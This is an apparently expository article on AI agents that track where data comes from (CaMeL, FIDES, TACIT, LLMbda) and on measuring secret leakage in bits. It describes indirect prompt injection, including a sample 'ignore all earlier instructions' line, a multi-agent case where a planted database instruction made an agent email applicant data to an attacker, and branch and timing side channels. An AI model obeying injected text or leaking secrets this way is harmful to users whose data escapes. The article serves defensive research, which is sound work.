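# Measuring how much secret information leaks from AI agents that track the provenance of data

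## Agents that track where data came from

A provenance-tracking agent is an AI agent whose surrounding software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks that record before the agent takes a consequential action. Researchers have built several since 2025, mainly because an agent that reads other people's text can end up following instructions in it. The checks can stop an agent from copying a secret into an email to a stranger. They do less to stop a stranger from inferring the secret from which web pages the agent requests, how many, how quickly, and whether it stops halfway. Quantitative information flow (QIF), a branch of computer security, measures in bits how much a stranger can learn this way.

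These agents are language models with tools. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches a mailbox or fetches a web page, and the model cannot run it directly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model writes a request that names a tool and its arguments. The application around the model runs the tool, or declines to, and appends the result to the conversation. The model then rereads the whole conversation as one string of text and writes either another request or a final answer.

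Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, from a stranger, contains a line telling the reader to ignore all earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's line in a single string, so it may act on both. This is prompt injection, a name the software developer Simon Willison coined in 2022. The injection is indirect when the instruction arrives in material the agent reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of indirect injection, planted one instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and disguised another in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. The disguised instruction still worked.

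Companies as well as criminals write such text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and for their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

### From detecting attacks to restricting data

The first defences against prompt injection tried to recognise hostile text, or to train models to ignore it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that by defining the query's structure before inserting the user's text, so that the database cannot read the text as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting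 bad queries. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser separate commands from data in this way, so software outside the model has to separate them.

Detection also had a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. OpenAI conceded in a December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

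Models have improved a lot since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on browser agents running its model Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after fifteen attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 ranks that model as the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

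Tracking the data is probably still worth the trouble, because a low measured rate covers only the attacks that were tried, and a real attacker can try others. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". An agent can also leak information when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user named Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed to ask about them. An agent trying to be helpful might tell him. Labels catch this leak because only Alex and Priya may read her message and only Alex and Marco may read his, so only Alex may read a reply that draws on both.

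### One request in CaMeL

Most current designs descend from a proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), made before anyone had built such a system. It splits the work between two language models. The planner model (Willison's "privileged" model) takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software between them gives the planner model variable names instead of the text, so the planner model can ask to summarize `$VAR1` and then display `$VAR2` without seeing what either one holds. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only picks a category from a fixed list, the software can verify the answer and pass it to the planner model.

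CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds tags to this structure. Take a request that Willison uses to explain it: send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, with his address and the document's name both somewhere in the meeting notes. The planner model sees the request and none of the notes. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
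address = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", notes, EmailAddress)
title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes, Text)
doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the first line returns the notes, the interpreter attaches a tag to them, which CaMeL calls a capability. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension that checks plans before they run, describes a capability as having two parts. Sources records where the value came from, and Readers records who may read it. The second line hands the notes to the quarantined model, which must return a value in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores this value as `address` and tags it as coming from the notes. It tags the title and the document in the same way.

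Before the last line runs, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A sensible policy for `send_email` allows the message if the user already trusts the recipient and prompts the user otherwise. It can also check whether the recipient is among the document's permitted readers.

An attacker could add a line to the notes that gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The planner model never reads the notes, so the sequence of tool calls does not change, but the quarantined model may well return the wrong address. In Willison's pattern, which has the two models but no tags, the document would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's designers identified this flaw. In CaMeL, the injection can change the value of `address` but cannot remove its tag, so the policy either blocks the email or requires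 the user's approval.

No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, but CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who collect these figures, also report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens. People also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries most that people who see too many approval dialogs will start saying yes to everything.

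### FIDES and TACIT

In Microsoft's FIDES, the planner model picks each tool call after seeing the previous result, as in an ordinary agent, rather than writing a complete program in advance. Every message in the conversation carries labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. One secret result would raise the label of everything after it and block most later calls, so FIDES moves such a result into a variable and shows the planner model only the variable's name. To use the contents, the planner model can open the variable and accept the stricter label, or ask a quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type. The type becomes part of the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text. In tests by Costa and colleagues on AgentDojo, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every injection. With policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic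 planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Microsoft has since added experimental support for labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, and to its Agent Framework for developers.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which does most of its checking before any code runs. The agent submits its actions as code in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which resources each piece of code can use. "Capability" has a different meaning in TACIT, where it is a program object that grants access to a folder, a list of network hosts or a set of commands. Code without the object cannot reach the resource. Secret files arrive inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Code may transform the contents only with a pure function, which holds no capabilities and so cannot write a file or send a request, and the result stays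 wrapped. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it gets asterisks, while the user's own terminal shows the contents. The trust assumptions also differ, because TACIT's designers treat the cloud-hosted model that writes the code as a possible attacker and let a separate, trusted local model read the secrets. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

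### Who is watching

These systems control where data may go, but information can still escape through side channels, in which a system's behaviour reveals it. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found that most control actions well but handle side channels poorly.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a shared page that mixed real private records with invented ones and asked it to clean the page up. The agent refused to delete the real records, so anyone with access to the page could tell which ones they were, even though the agent had written nothing secret. Someone who could see only the agent's network traffic would have learned much less. How much leaks depends on what the attacker can observe, and an agent can be observed at several points.

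| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Web server that receives requests | The address, contents, order, number and arrival times of requests to that server | The pages it sends back |
| Tool provider | The arguments and timing of every call to that tool | The tool's results |
| Another user of the same machine | How busy the machine is and how long work takes | The load on the machine |
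| Observer of network traffic | Destinations, sizes and times of messages, but not encrypted contents | Nothing, if the observer only listens |
| Author of an injected document | Nothing directly | The text that the agent's models read |

The web server needs the least effort, because an agent that browses will contact it anyway. Willison pointed out in 2023 that an agent can put private data in the address of a page it requests, a link it shows the user, or an image that loads automatically. Label checks deal with these crude leaks, but the server still gets everything else listed in its row of the table.

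The company that runs a language model is a kind of tool provider, and what it learns depends on the agent's design. In CaMeL, the provider of the planner model sees the user's request but never the results of tools. An attacker who writes an injected document can influence the agent but can't observe it, so they usually need a second point of access to collect any information. A website that serves instructions to agents and then logs their next requests can both influence and observe them.

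Researchers make different assumptions about who the adversary is and what they can observe. Costa and colleagues assume an adversary who can tamper with untrusted data and observe the effects of some tool calls, but their formal model leaves out timing and the length of network packets. Shim and colleagues study an outsider who corresponds with the agent, and they exclude the analysis of traffic patterns. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that two systems can both count as secure against quite different adversaries. Leakage also depends on who receives the information. A company that stores a user's secret learns nothing new about it when an agent fetches it, but a stranger might learn a good deal from the agent's next web request.

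### A code from 0 to 15

For example, suppose a private store holds a user's locker code, a whole number from 0 to 15, with each value equally likely. Four well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify the code, so the secret is 4 bits. The agent's plan reads the code and also fetches pages from a public website. The policy permits those requests as long as their arguments contain neither the code nor anything computed from it. The attacker knows the plan and the policy and, unless stated otherwise, runs the website.

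Say the user wants to know the code and also when the building with the locker closes. Lockers 0 to 7 are in the east hall and 8 to 15 in the west hall. The planner model writes:

```
code = read_locker_code()
if code < 8:
    page = fetch_page("east hall hours")
else:
    page = fetch_page("west hall hours")
show_user(code, page)
```

The planner model wrote both page names before the code was read, and neither name contains any part of it. A policy that checks the arguments of each call will therefore allow either request (CaMeL has an optional strict mode that also takes account of the branch). The user gets the right answer, but the server's log shows which page the agent fetched. This lets the attacker rule out eight of the sixteen possible codes, which leaks one of the code's four bits.

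A different plan might leak more, or nothing. An error message, a second request, or a pause before the first request could each narrow down the code further. Residual leakage is the information that still reaches an attacker after every label check has passed. Measuring it means working out how much of the 4 bits reaches a given attacker under a given plan and policy.

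## What the tracking guarantees and what it lets through

Suppose the last four lockers, 12 to 15, stand beside a clinic, and a plan contains this line:

```
if code >= 12: search_web("clinic")
```

As with the east and west hall pages, the request contains no part of the code, but an attacker who runs the search engine and knows the plan can tell from the request that the code is 12, 13, 14 or 15. If the plan runs and no request comes, the code must be one of the other twelve possible codes. This is an implicit flow, in which the path the program takes reveals information about the secret. Calling `search_web("locker " + code)` would be an explicit flow, because the program puts the secret into the text it sends.

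Two formal properties make the difference between these flows exact, and the clinic search satisfies only one of them.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. Take two starting states that agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets, and run the same program on both. The program has noninterference if an outsider observes the same thing each time, whichever two states one picks. Write d1 =L d2 when two states agree on their public data (L stands for "low" secrecy), and P(d) for the state that program P leaves behind when it starts from d. Noninterference then requires:

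```
if d1 =L d2, then P(d1) =L P(d2)
```

The search engine's log counts as public data because the attacker can read it. If the clinic line runs with code 13, the word "clinic" is added to the log, but with code 5 the log stays empty. Because the logs differ, the line violates noninterference. Nobody could discover this from one run, since the log entry looks the same whether the plan searches only when the code is high or every time. Noninterference is defined over pairs of runs, so it is awkward to enforce with software that watches one run at a time.

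Most label trackers aim lower. Taint tracking, the general name for following data by its labels, came into wide use before anyone had settled what security property it enforces. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, proposed an answer that takes the program's path as given and considers only the data that moves along it. Run the program from d1 and record what it did as a function g, meaning the steps it actually took, with every branch already decided. Then apply the same g to d2, even if the program would really have taken another path from there. The public results must match:

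```
if d1 =L d2, then g(d1) =L g(d2)
```

When the code is 13, the effect of the clinic line is to add the word "clinic" to the log. Applying that same effect to the state where the code is 5 also adds "clinic", so the line satisfies explicit secrecy. A search tool that copied the code from the store into the log would not satisfy it, because the tool's effect would write 13 in one case and 5 in the other.

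Many intermediate properties are possible between these. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld describe trackers ranging from tainting, which follows only data, to full control of both data and program paths. Along this range, trackers that catch more leaks allow fewer useful programs.

### Why FIDES stops at explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for an agent loop with label tracking, the basis of FIDES. They describe the agent by its planner state σ, the latest message m, and a datastore d that the tools read and write. The pair (σ, m) satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every datastore d1:

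```
whenever  (σ, m, d1)  →g*  (σ', m', d1')
then      g(d1) =L g(d2)   for every d2 with d1 =L d2
```

The arrow stands for any number of steps of the agent loop, and g for their combined effect on the datastore. The proof assumes an attacker who sees everything the tools write to public variables. It also treats the language model as deterministic, so that the same conversation always produces the same reply, although deployed models often don't behave that way.

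They rejected noninterference as too restrictive. Once an agent had read anything secret, it would no longer be able to call a tool with public effects, because the decision to call it might depend on what the agent had read. For example, an agent that had read the locker code could not then look up the building's opening hours, even with a fixed query. Explicit secrecy avoids this restriction, and TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, made the same compromise.

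Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sees the sequence of tool calls may still "infer limited information leaked through the decisions made by the agent". "Limited" seems optimistic, since the definition of explicit secrecy sets no limit. A plan with a separate branch for each of sixteen possible codes, each using a different harmless search term, satisfies explicit secrecy but reveals the whole code to the attacker.

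### CaMeL's strict mode

CaMeL's optional strict mode addresses this problem. In normal mode, the word "clinic" counts as public because it is a constant in the plan, so the policy allows the search. In strict mode, the interpreter also records that everything inside a branch depends on the branch's condition. The search then inherits the restrictions on the locker code, and a policy that keeps the code from the search engine also blocks the search. Because strict mode applies to every step in the branch, it also blocks some calls that a user would consider harmless.

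The CaMeL paper works through three examples of indirect leakage, which Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, summarise:

| Example | How the secret gets out | CaMeL's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional request | The program contacts an outside server only if a secret condition holds | Strict mode |
| Exception | An error that depends on a secret changes the program's later visible actions | Strict mode |
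| Clock | The program uses the time to obtain information | The interpreter provides no clock |

Removing the clock stops a plan from measuring time, but an outside server can still use its own clock to time the requests it receives.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, are wrong to write that CaMeL "omits side-channel concerns", as the three examples show. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, also describe CaMeL blocking an email because the decision to send it depended on a secret bank balance. Tallam and Miller's own remedies include switching on strict mode automatically for any loop whose length depends on a secret. They are right about the narrower point that CaMeL's ordinary data-flow checks don't stop leaks through loop counts, errors or timing.

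### A proof for the LLMbda calculus

Tallam and Miller also recommended a machine-checked proof of noninterference for CaMeL, which came with no such theorem. Garby and colleagues have since proved one for their own system, LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with operations for prompting a model, forking or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, as does the conversation. When a program branches on a secret, everything it does inside the branch takes on the secret's label, and the interpreter stops it if it tries to add a message to a public conversation from inside the branch.

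The property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Probabilistic" means that it compares the probabilities of outcomes, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. "Termination-insensitive" means that it still allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes.

Suppose two starting points differ only in data that a given observer may not see. For each starting point, every result the observer could end up with has a probability, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a single table of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, in which each result's probability is at least as large as it is from either starting point.

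Suppose the observer can see whether the clinic search took place. "No search" has probability 1 with code 5, and "search" has probability 1 with code 13. A table at least as large as both would need a 1 in each entry, for a total of 2. The theorem allows a total of at most 1, so no LLMbda program can look like the clinic line to this observer. The theorem also excludes a version that searches only half the time for high codes, because that table would total 1.5. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If some runs don't finish, the statistical distance between the two sets can be at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing, so a halt can still leak something.

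In the proof, Garby and colleagues construct the table by defining a second way of running programs, which replaces a computation with an empty placeholder as soon as its label becomes secret. The resulting table can't depend on the secret, so it is the same for both starting points, and it gives every visible result at least as much probability as the real run does. Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, has checked the argument. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes partway through a run, and it doesn't require the model to be well behaved.

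Garby and colleagues also wrote a banking agent, Randori, in LLMbda. Its results give some idea of whether noninterference is as restrictive as Costa and colleagues thought. They ran each of AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks three times, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and no attacks. Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs with its label checks always on. CaMeL completed 32 without its policies and 18 with them.

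This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether secrets leak, because AgentDojo measures whether injections succeed. Randori's plans can also use an operation called `endorse` to relabel untrusted data as trusted. Removing that operation lowered the score from 36 to 30 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

The calculus also differs from a running agent. The theorem assumes all data sources are inside the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. Randori's bank account, for example, is a simulation written in LLMbda. Someone still has to label the sources correctly and keep checks on the sensitive tools. A separate proof, that the interpreter follows the calculus, assumes each model reply is an independent draw from a fixed distribution given the conversation so far.

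The request to the model goes through ordinary network code, which the proofs treat as an unknown function. The company that runs the model receives the conversation, including any secrets in it, but the theorem does not include the company as an observer. The theorem also excludes anyone who times the run or watches its network traffic, because it compares only the final conversation and the final value.

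### When every check has passed

If the checks enforce explicit secrecy, information can leak even when every check passes, as the clinic search shows. If they enforce noninterference, an operator who sees every check pass can conclude that nothing leaked only if the labels and the list of observables are complete, the interpreter works correctly, and nobody has released anything on purpose.

Labels are most easily lost where data enters a system or passes between its parts. By default, FIDES treats the user's message as trusted and public, so a locker code in that message starts out unprotected. A label can also disappear when a value enters a model's conversation, as Odersky and colleagues point out about CaMeL, or when one agent gives instructions to another.

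Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed how the problem occurs between agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using three CaMeL agents. One queried a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent notifications. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent handled it as untrusted data but included it in a written request to the notification agent, which treats any request as coming from its user. The notification agent then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker's address.

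Every agent had followed its own plan. The researchers had set no data policies, so the test shows untrusted text coming to be treated as trusted rather than a policy check failing. Their fix sends this text separately from the instructions, with its tags attached. Across five models on their benchmark, the fix reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero.

Noninterference covers only the observations that someone thought to include, and these are harder to list than labels. A plan that sends the same requests for every locker code satisfies noninterference for an observer who sees only the contents of a web server's log, but it might still take longer for some codes than for others. Fu and colleagues inferred an agent's confidential approval setting just by timing their own work on a graphics processor that the agent shared.

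The interpreter may have bugs, too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program actually takes. Their example uses a bank balance. Adapted to the locker code, it looks like this:

```
flag = True
near = True
if code >= 12: flag = False
if flag: near = False
if near: search_web("clinic")
```

With code 13, the program sets `flag` to False and labels it secret. It then skips `near = False`, so `near` stays True and CaMeL never labels it secret. The last line therefore runs the search under a condition labeled public. With code 5, the program skips `flag = False`, so `flag` stays public, `near` becomes False, and no search takes place. Every check passes in both cases, and the attacker can tell whether the code is at least 12 by whether the search takes place.

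Computer scientists have known about this trick since the 1970s. LLMbda blocks its own version of the trick by refusing any change to a public conversation inside a secret branch. The practical risk in CaMeL is probably small, because the planner model never reads untrusted text and so is unlikely to write such a convoluted plan. A simpler bug may matter more. When a plan inserted an untrusted value into a piece of text, CaMeL treated the resulting text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues built their extension on the same interpreter and acknowledge that it inherits the missed labels.

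Even a perfect interpreter depends on the rules people give it. *SPA* (2026), which proposes another labelling design for agents, warns that when people write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee holds only if every policy is correct and complete.

Finally, a check can pass because someone meant to release the information. This is called declassification, and many useful agents need some of it. If the user approves a message that gives the locker code to a friend, all 4 bits get out, but nothing has malfunctioned. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that lets confidential data out if the decision to send it came entirely from trusted sources, on the assumption that the release was intentional. The yes-or-no answers that a FIDES policy can allow are also declassification.

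Garby and colleagues object that, on a given run, nobody can tell whether a value FIDES lets through is an intended release or a leak. In LLMbda, each relabelling must appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find it. A second theorem shows that relabelling untrusted data as trusted can't weaken the protection of secrets.

When all four conditions hold, noninterference is a strong guarantee, except that a halt may reveal some information. But a plan either satisfies noninterference or doesn't, and the same is true of explicit secrecy. Shim and colleagues contrast this with quantitative methods, which measure how much information leaks. The clinic search leaves the attacker with four or twelve possible codes, and the plan with sixteen branches leaves only one. Both plans fail noninterference and satisfy explicit secrecy, so neither property distinguishes a partial leak from a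 total one.

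## How leakage is measured in bits

An analyst can tell a partial leak from a total one by comparing what an attacker knows about a secret before and after observing the system. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), sums up the comparison in one line:

```
initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty
```

The line does not define "uncertainty". A thief who gets one try at the locker and a thief who can keep trying both start with the same sixteen possible codes, but the same clue may help one much more than the other. Researchers have therefore defined several measures, all in bits, which sometimes give very different results for the same program.

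### Prior, channel and posterior

All the measures start from a prior and a channel, both of which the attacker knows. The prior, π, gives the probability of each possible secret before the attacker has seen anything. For the locker code, π is 1/16 for every value. The channel, C, is a table with a row for each secret and a column for each observable, meaning each thing the attacker might see. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of observable y when the secret is x, so each row adds up to 1.

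The plan that searches for "clinic" when the code is at least 12 has this channel:

| Code | Search | No search |
|---|---|---|
| Each code from 0 to 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Each code from 12 to 15 | 1 | 0 |

This channel is deterministic, because the code settles what the attacker sees. If the plan searched only half the time for high codes, the entries in the lower row would both be 1/2. The attacker would then have to reason with probabilities, using Bayes' rule:

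```
p(y)     = sum over x of  π(x) · C(x, y)
p(x | y) = π(x) · C(x, y) / p(y)
```

The updated probabilities p(x | y) are called the posterior. In the half-the-time version, the attacker sees no search with probability 12/16 + 4/16 · 1/2 = 7/8. Given no search, each code from 0 to 11 has probability 1/14 and each code from 12 to 15 has probability 1/28. The attacker can't rule out any code, but knows that each low code is twice as likely as each high one.

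The framework assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. If an agent published a scrambled password, every measure below would count the whole password as leaked, even if unscrambling it would take a century.

### Learning whether the code is 7

Suppose locker 7 has a faulty door, and the planner model writes:

```
if code == 7: search_web("locker repairs")
```

The attacker, who runs the search engine, learns whether the code is 7 and nothing else.

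The older way to measure this leak uses Shannon entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to transmit a value as efficiently as possible. Shannon leakage is the average drop in entropy, also known as mutual information:

```
H(π)            = sum over x of  π(x) · log2(1 / π(x))
Shannon leakage = H(π) − sum over y of  p(y) · H(posterior given y)
```

The code starts with 4 bits of entropy. The search takes place with probability 1/16, in which case no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, fifteen equally likely codes remain, with an entropy of log2 15, or 3.91 bits. The average remaining entropy is 15/16 · 3.91 = 3.66 bits, so the plan leaks 0.34 bits.

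For a deterministic program, Shannon leakage equals the entropy of the output. If all secrets are equally likely, a tool can compute this entropy by counting how many secrets lead to each output. *Scalable Precise Computation of Shannon Entropy* (Lai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, PSE.

Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. This chance is the Bayes vulnerability, V, and min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it grows:

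```
V(π)                = largest π(x)
V(π, C)             = sum over y of  p(y) · (largest p(x | y))
                    = sum over y of  (largest π(x) · C(x, y))
min-entropy leakage = log2( V(π, C) / V(π) )
```

Without the observation, the attacker guesses correctly 1/16 of the time. With it, the attacker is always right when the search takes place, which contributes 1/16 · 1 = 1/16. When there is no search, the attacker picks one of the other fifteen codes, which contributes 15/16 · 1/15 = 1/16. The total is 2/16, twice the original chance, so the observation leaks log2 2 = 1 bit.

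Both figures are right, because they measure different things. Shannon leakage measures the average drop in the attacker's uncertainty, and fifteen times out of sixteen the attacker eliminates only one code. Min-entropy leakage measures how much the odds of guessing the code in one try improve. Without knowing whether a search happened, the attacker has to settle on one code. An attacker who knows can guess 7 after a search and, say, 3 after no search, and so is right for two of the sixteen codes instead of one.

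The same reasoning works for any deterministic channel with equally likely secrets. If there are m possible outcomes, the attacker can prepare m guesses, one for each, so the chance of success grows m times and the channel leaks log2 m bits. It doesn't matter how the secrets are divided among the outcomes. For Shannon leakage it matters a lot:

| What the requests reveal | Possible outcomes | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage |
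|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code is 7 | 2 | 0.34 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether the code is at least 12 | 2 | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Which hall the locker is in | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The exact code, through sixteen branches | 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

### Smith's two programs

When Smith wrote, most researchers in the field had settled on Shannon leakage. He argued that it says little about whether an attacker can guess the secret, using two programs that read a secret of 8k bits (k is any whole number from 2 up, and all values are equally likely):

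```
Program A:  if secret is divisible by 8: output secret
            else: output 1

Program B:  output the last k + 1 bits of secret
```

Program A outputs the whole 8k-bit secret one time in eight and outputs 1 otherwise. Its Shannon leakage is 7/8 · log2(8/7) + 1/8 · 8k, or about k + 0.169 bits. Program B leaks k + 1 bits. For a 64-bit secret (k = 8), A leaks about 8.17 bits and B leaks 9, so B leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure.

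Most people with a secret to protect would consider A worse, because an attacker watching it learns the entire secret in one run out of eight. An attacker watching B always has 55 bits left to guess, and the chance of guessing them in one try is about one in 36 quadrillion. Min-entropy leakage reverses the ranking, at about 61 bits for A and 9 bits for B.

Fano's inequality converts the remaining Shannon entropy into a minimum probability that a single guess fails, but this minimum is often too low to be useful. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, the inequality guarantees only that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, when the true figure is above 99.99999%. The inequality cannot be tightened much in general, because for long secrets program A's real failure rate is close to the minimum.

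Shannon leakage is a suitable measure for some attackers. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) associate it with an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, and min-entropy leakage with an attacker who can guess only once.

Min-entropy leakage can also give similar values to programs that pose different threats. Smith compares program A with a third program, which always reveals all but the last three bits of a 64-bit secret. By his measure, both leak about 61 bits. If the attacker gets several guesses, the third program is clearly worse, because eight guesses are always enough to find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because its attacker knows when it is safe to guess. Smith concedes that a single number can't capture all these threats precisely.

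### Gain functions

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, responded by making the attacker's aim part of the measure. A gain function g(w, x) states what it is worth to the attacker to make guess w when the secret is x. The guess need not be a complete secret. It could be one digit of a code, or a list of three codes to try. The attacker picks whichever guess has the highest expected gain, and g-leakage compares that gain before and after the observation:

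```
V_g(π)    = max over w of  sum over x of  π(x) · g(w, x)
V_g(π, C) = sum over y of  p(y) · V_g(posterior given y)
g-leakage = log2( V_g(π, C) / V_g(π) )
```

A gain of 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else gives min-entropy leakage again.

Suppose a thief has time to force open three neighbouring lockers, so a guess within one of the code is good enough. Then g(w, x) is 1 if w and x differ by at most 1, and 0 otherwise. Before the thief observes anything, a guess of 5 succeeds if the code is 4, 5 or 6, which has probability 3/16.

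Suppose the thief can see whether the agent searches for locker repairs. A search reveals the code, which contributes 1/16 to the thief's chance of success. If the agent doesn't search, fifteen codes remain and a well-placed guess covers three of them, which contributes 15/16 · 3/15 = 3/16. The total is 4/16, up from 3/16 without the observation. The chance has grown by a factor of 4/3, so the leakage is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits.

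With the clinic search, the thief guesses 13 after a search and 5 after no search. Each guess covers three codes, so the thief's chance of success doubles from 3/16 to 6/16, and the leakage is 1 bit. The two plans leak equally to someone who needs the exact code, but the clinic search is more useful to this thief.

### Min-capacity

Choosing a prior and a gain function for every possible attacker is a lot to ask of someone deploying an agent. They may not know how users choose their codes, let alone what a stranger would do with a hint. Min-capacity avoids both questions. It is the largest min-entropy leakage that a channel can have under any prior, and the formula needs only the channel:

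```
min-capacity = log2( sum over y of  (largest C(x, y)) )
```

Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the table. In a deterministic channel, every outcome that can occur has a 1 somewhere in its column, so with m possible outcomes the sum is m and min-capacity is log2 m. The ordinary clinic search has two possible outcomes, so its min-capacity is 1 bit. The half-the-time version has column maxima of 1/2 and 1, so its min-capacity is log2 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

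For programs that always finish, the noninterference theorem for LLMbda limits the same sum to 1. Their min-capacity is therefore log2 1, or 0 bits, so noninterference is the special case in which min-capacity is zero.

Min-capacity also covers attackers who want something other than the exact secret. Whatever the prior, and whatever the gain function so long as it is never negative, g-leakage can't exceed min-capacity. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), call this the Miracle Theorem, although the proof is short:

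```
V_g(π, C) = sum over y of  max over w of  sum over x of  π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x)
          ≤ sum over y of  (largest C(x, y)) · max over w of  sum over x of  π(x) · g(w, x)
          = (sum of column maxima) · V_g(π)
```

The second line replaces every entry in a column with the largest one. If no gain is negative, this cannot lower the total. Dividing by V_g(π) and taking logarithms gives the theorem. The bound is as tight as possible, since the leakage equals it when all codes are equally likely and the attacker wants the exact code.

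So the clinic search at most doubles the expected gain of any attacker whose gains are non-negative. This holds even if the attacker wants to learn something the agent never handled. For example, people who rent lockers 12 to 15 might often be patients at the clinic, so a hint about the code would also be a hint about someone's health. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity limits what it reveals about any related fact, however strong the connection.

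The condition on negative gains excludes some realistic attackers. For example, a thief might gain 1 from a correct guess, lose 1 from a wrong guess, which sets off an alarm, and gain 0 by walking away. With sixteen equally likely codes, the thief's best choice is to walk away. If the thief can see the search for locker repairs, guessing after a search becomes worthwhile, and the expected gain rises from 0 to 1/16. Because the gain started at 0, the ratio is unbounded even though the min-capacity is 1 bit. Adding 1 to every gain would remove the negative values but also change the ratio.

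### Ratios and differences

The theorem limits the factor by which an attacker's gain can grow, and a factor can mislead when the stakes are very high or very low. If the locker holds $16,000, seeing whether the agent searches for repairs raises a thief's expected haul from $1,000 to $2,000. If it holds $16, the haul rises from $1 to $2. Both leaks are 1 bit. Additive leakage is the difference, $1,000 in one case and $1 in the other:

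```
additive g-leakage = V_g(π, C) − V_g(π)
```

A thief deciding whether an attack is worth the trouble would compare its cost with this figure.

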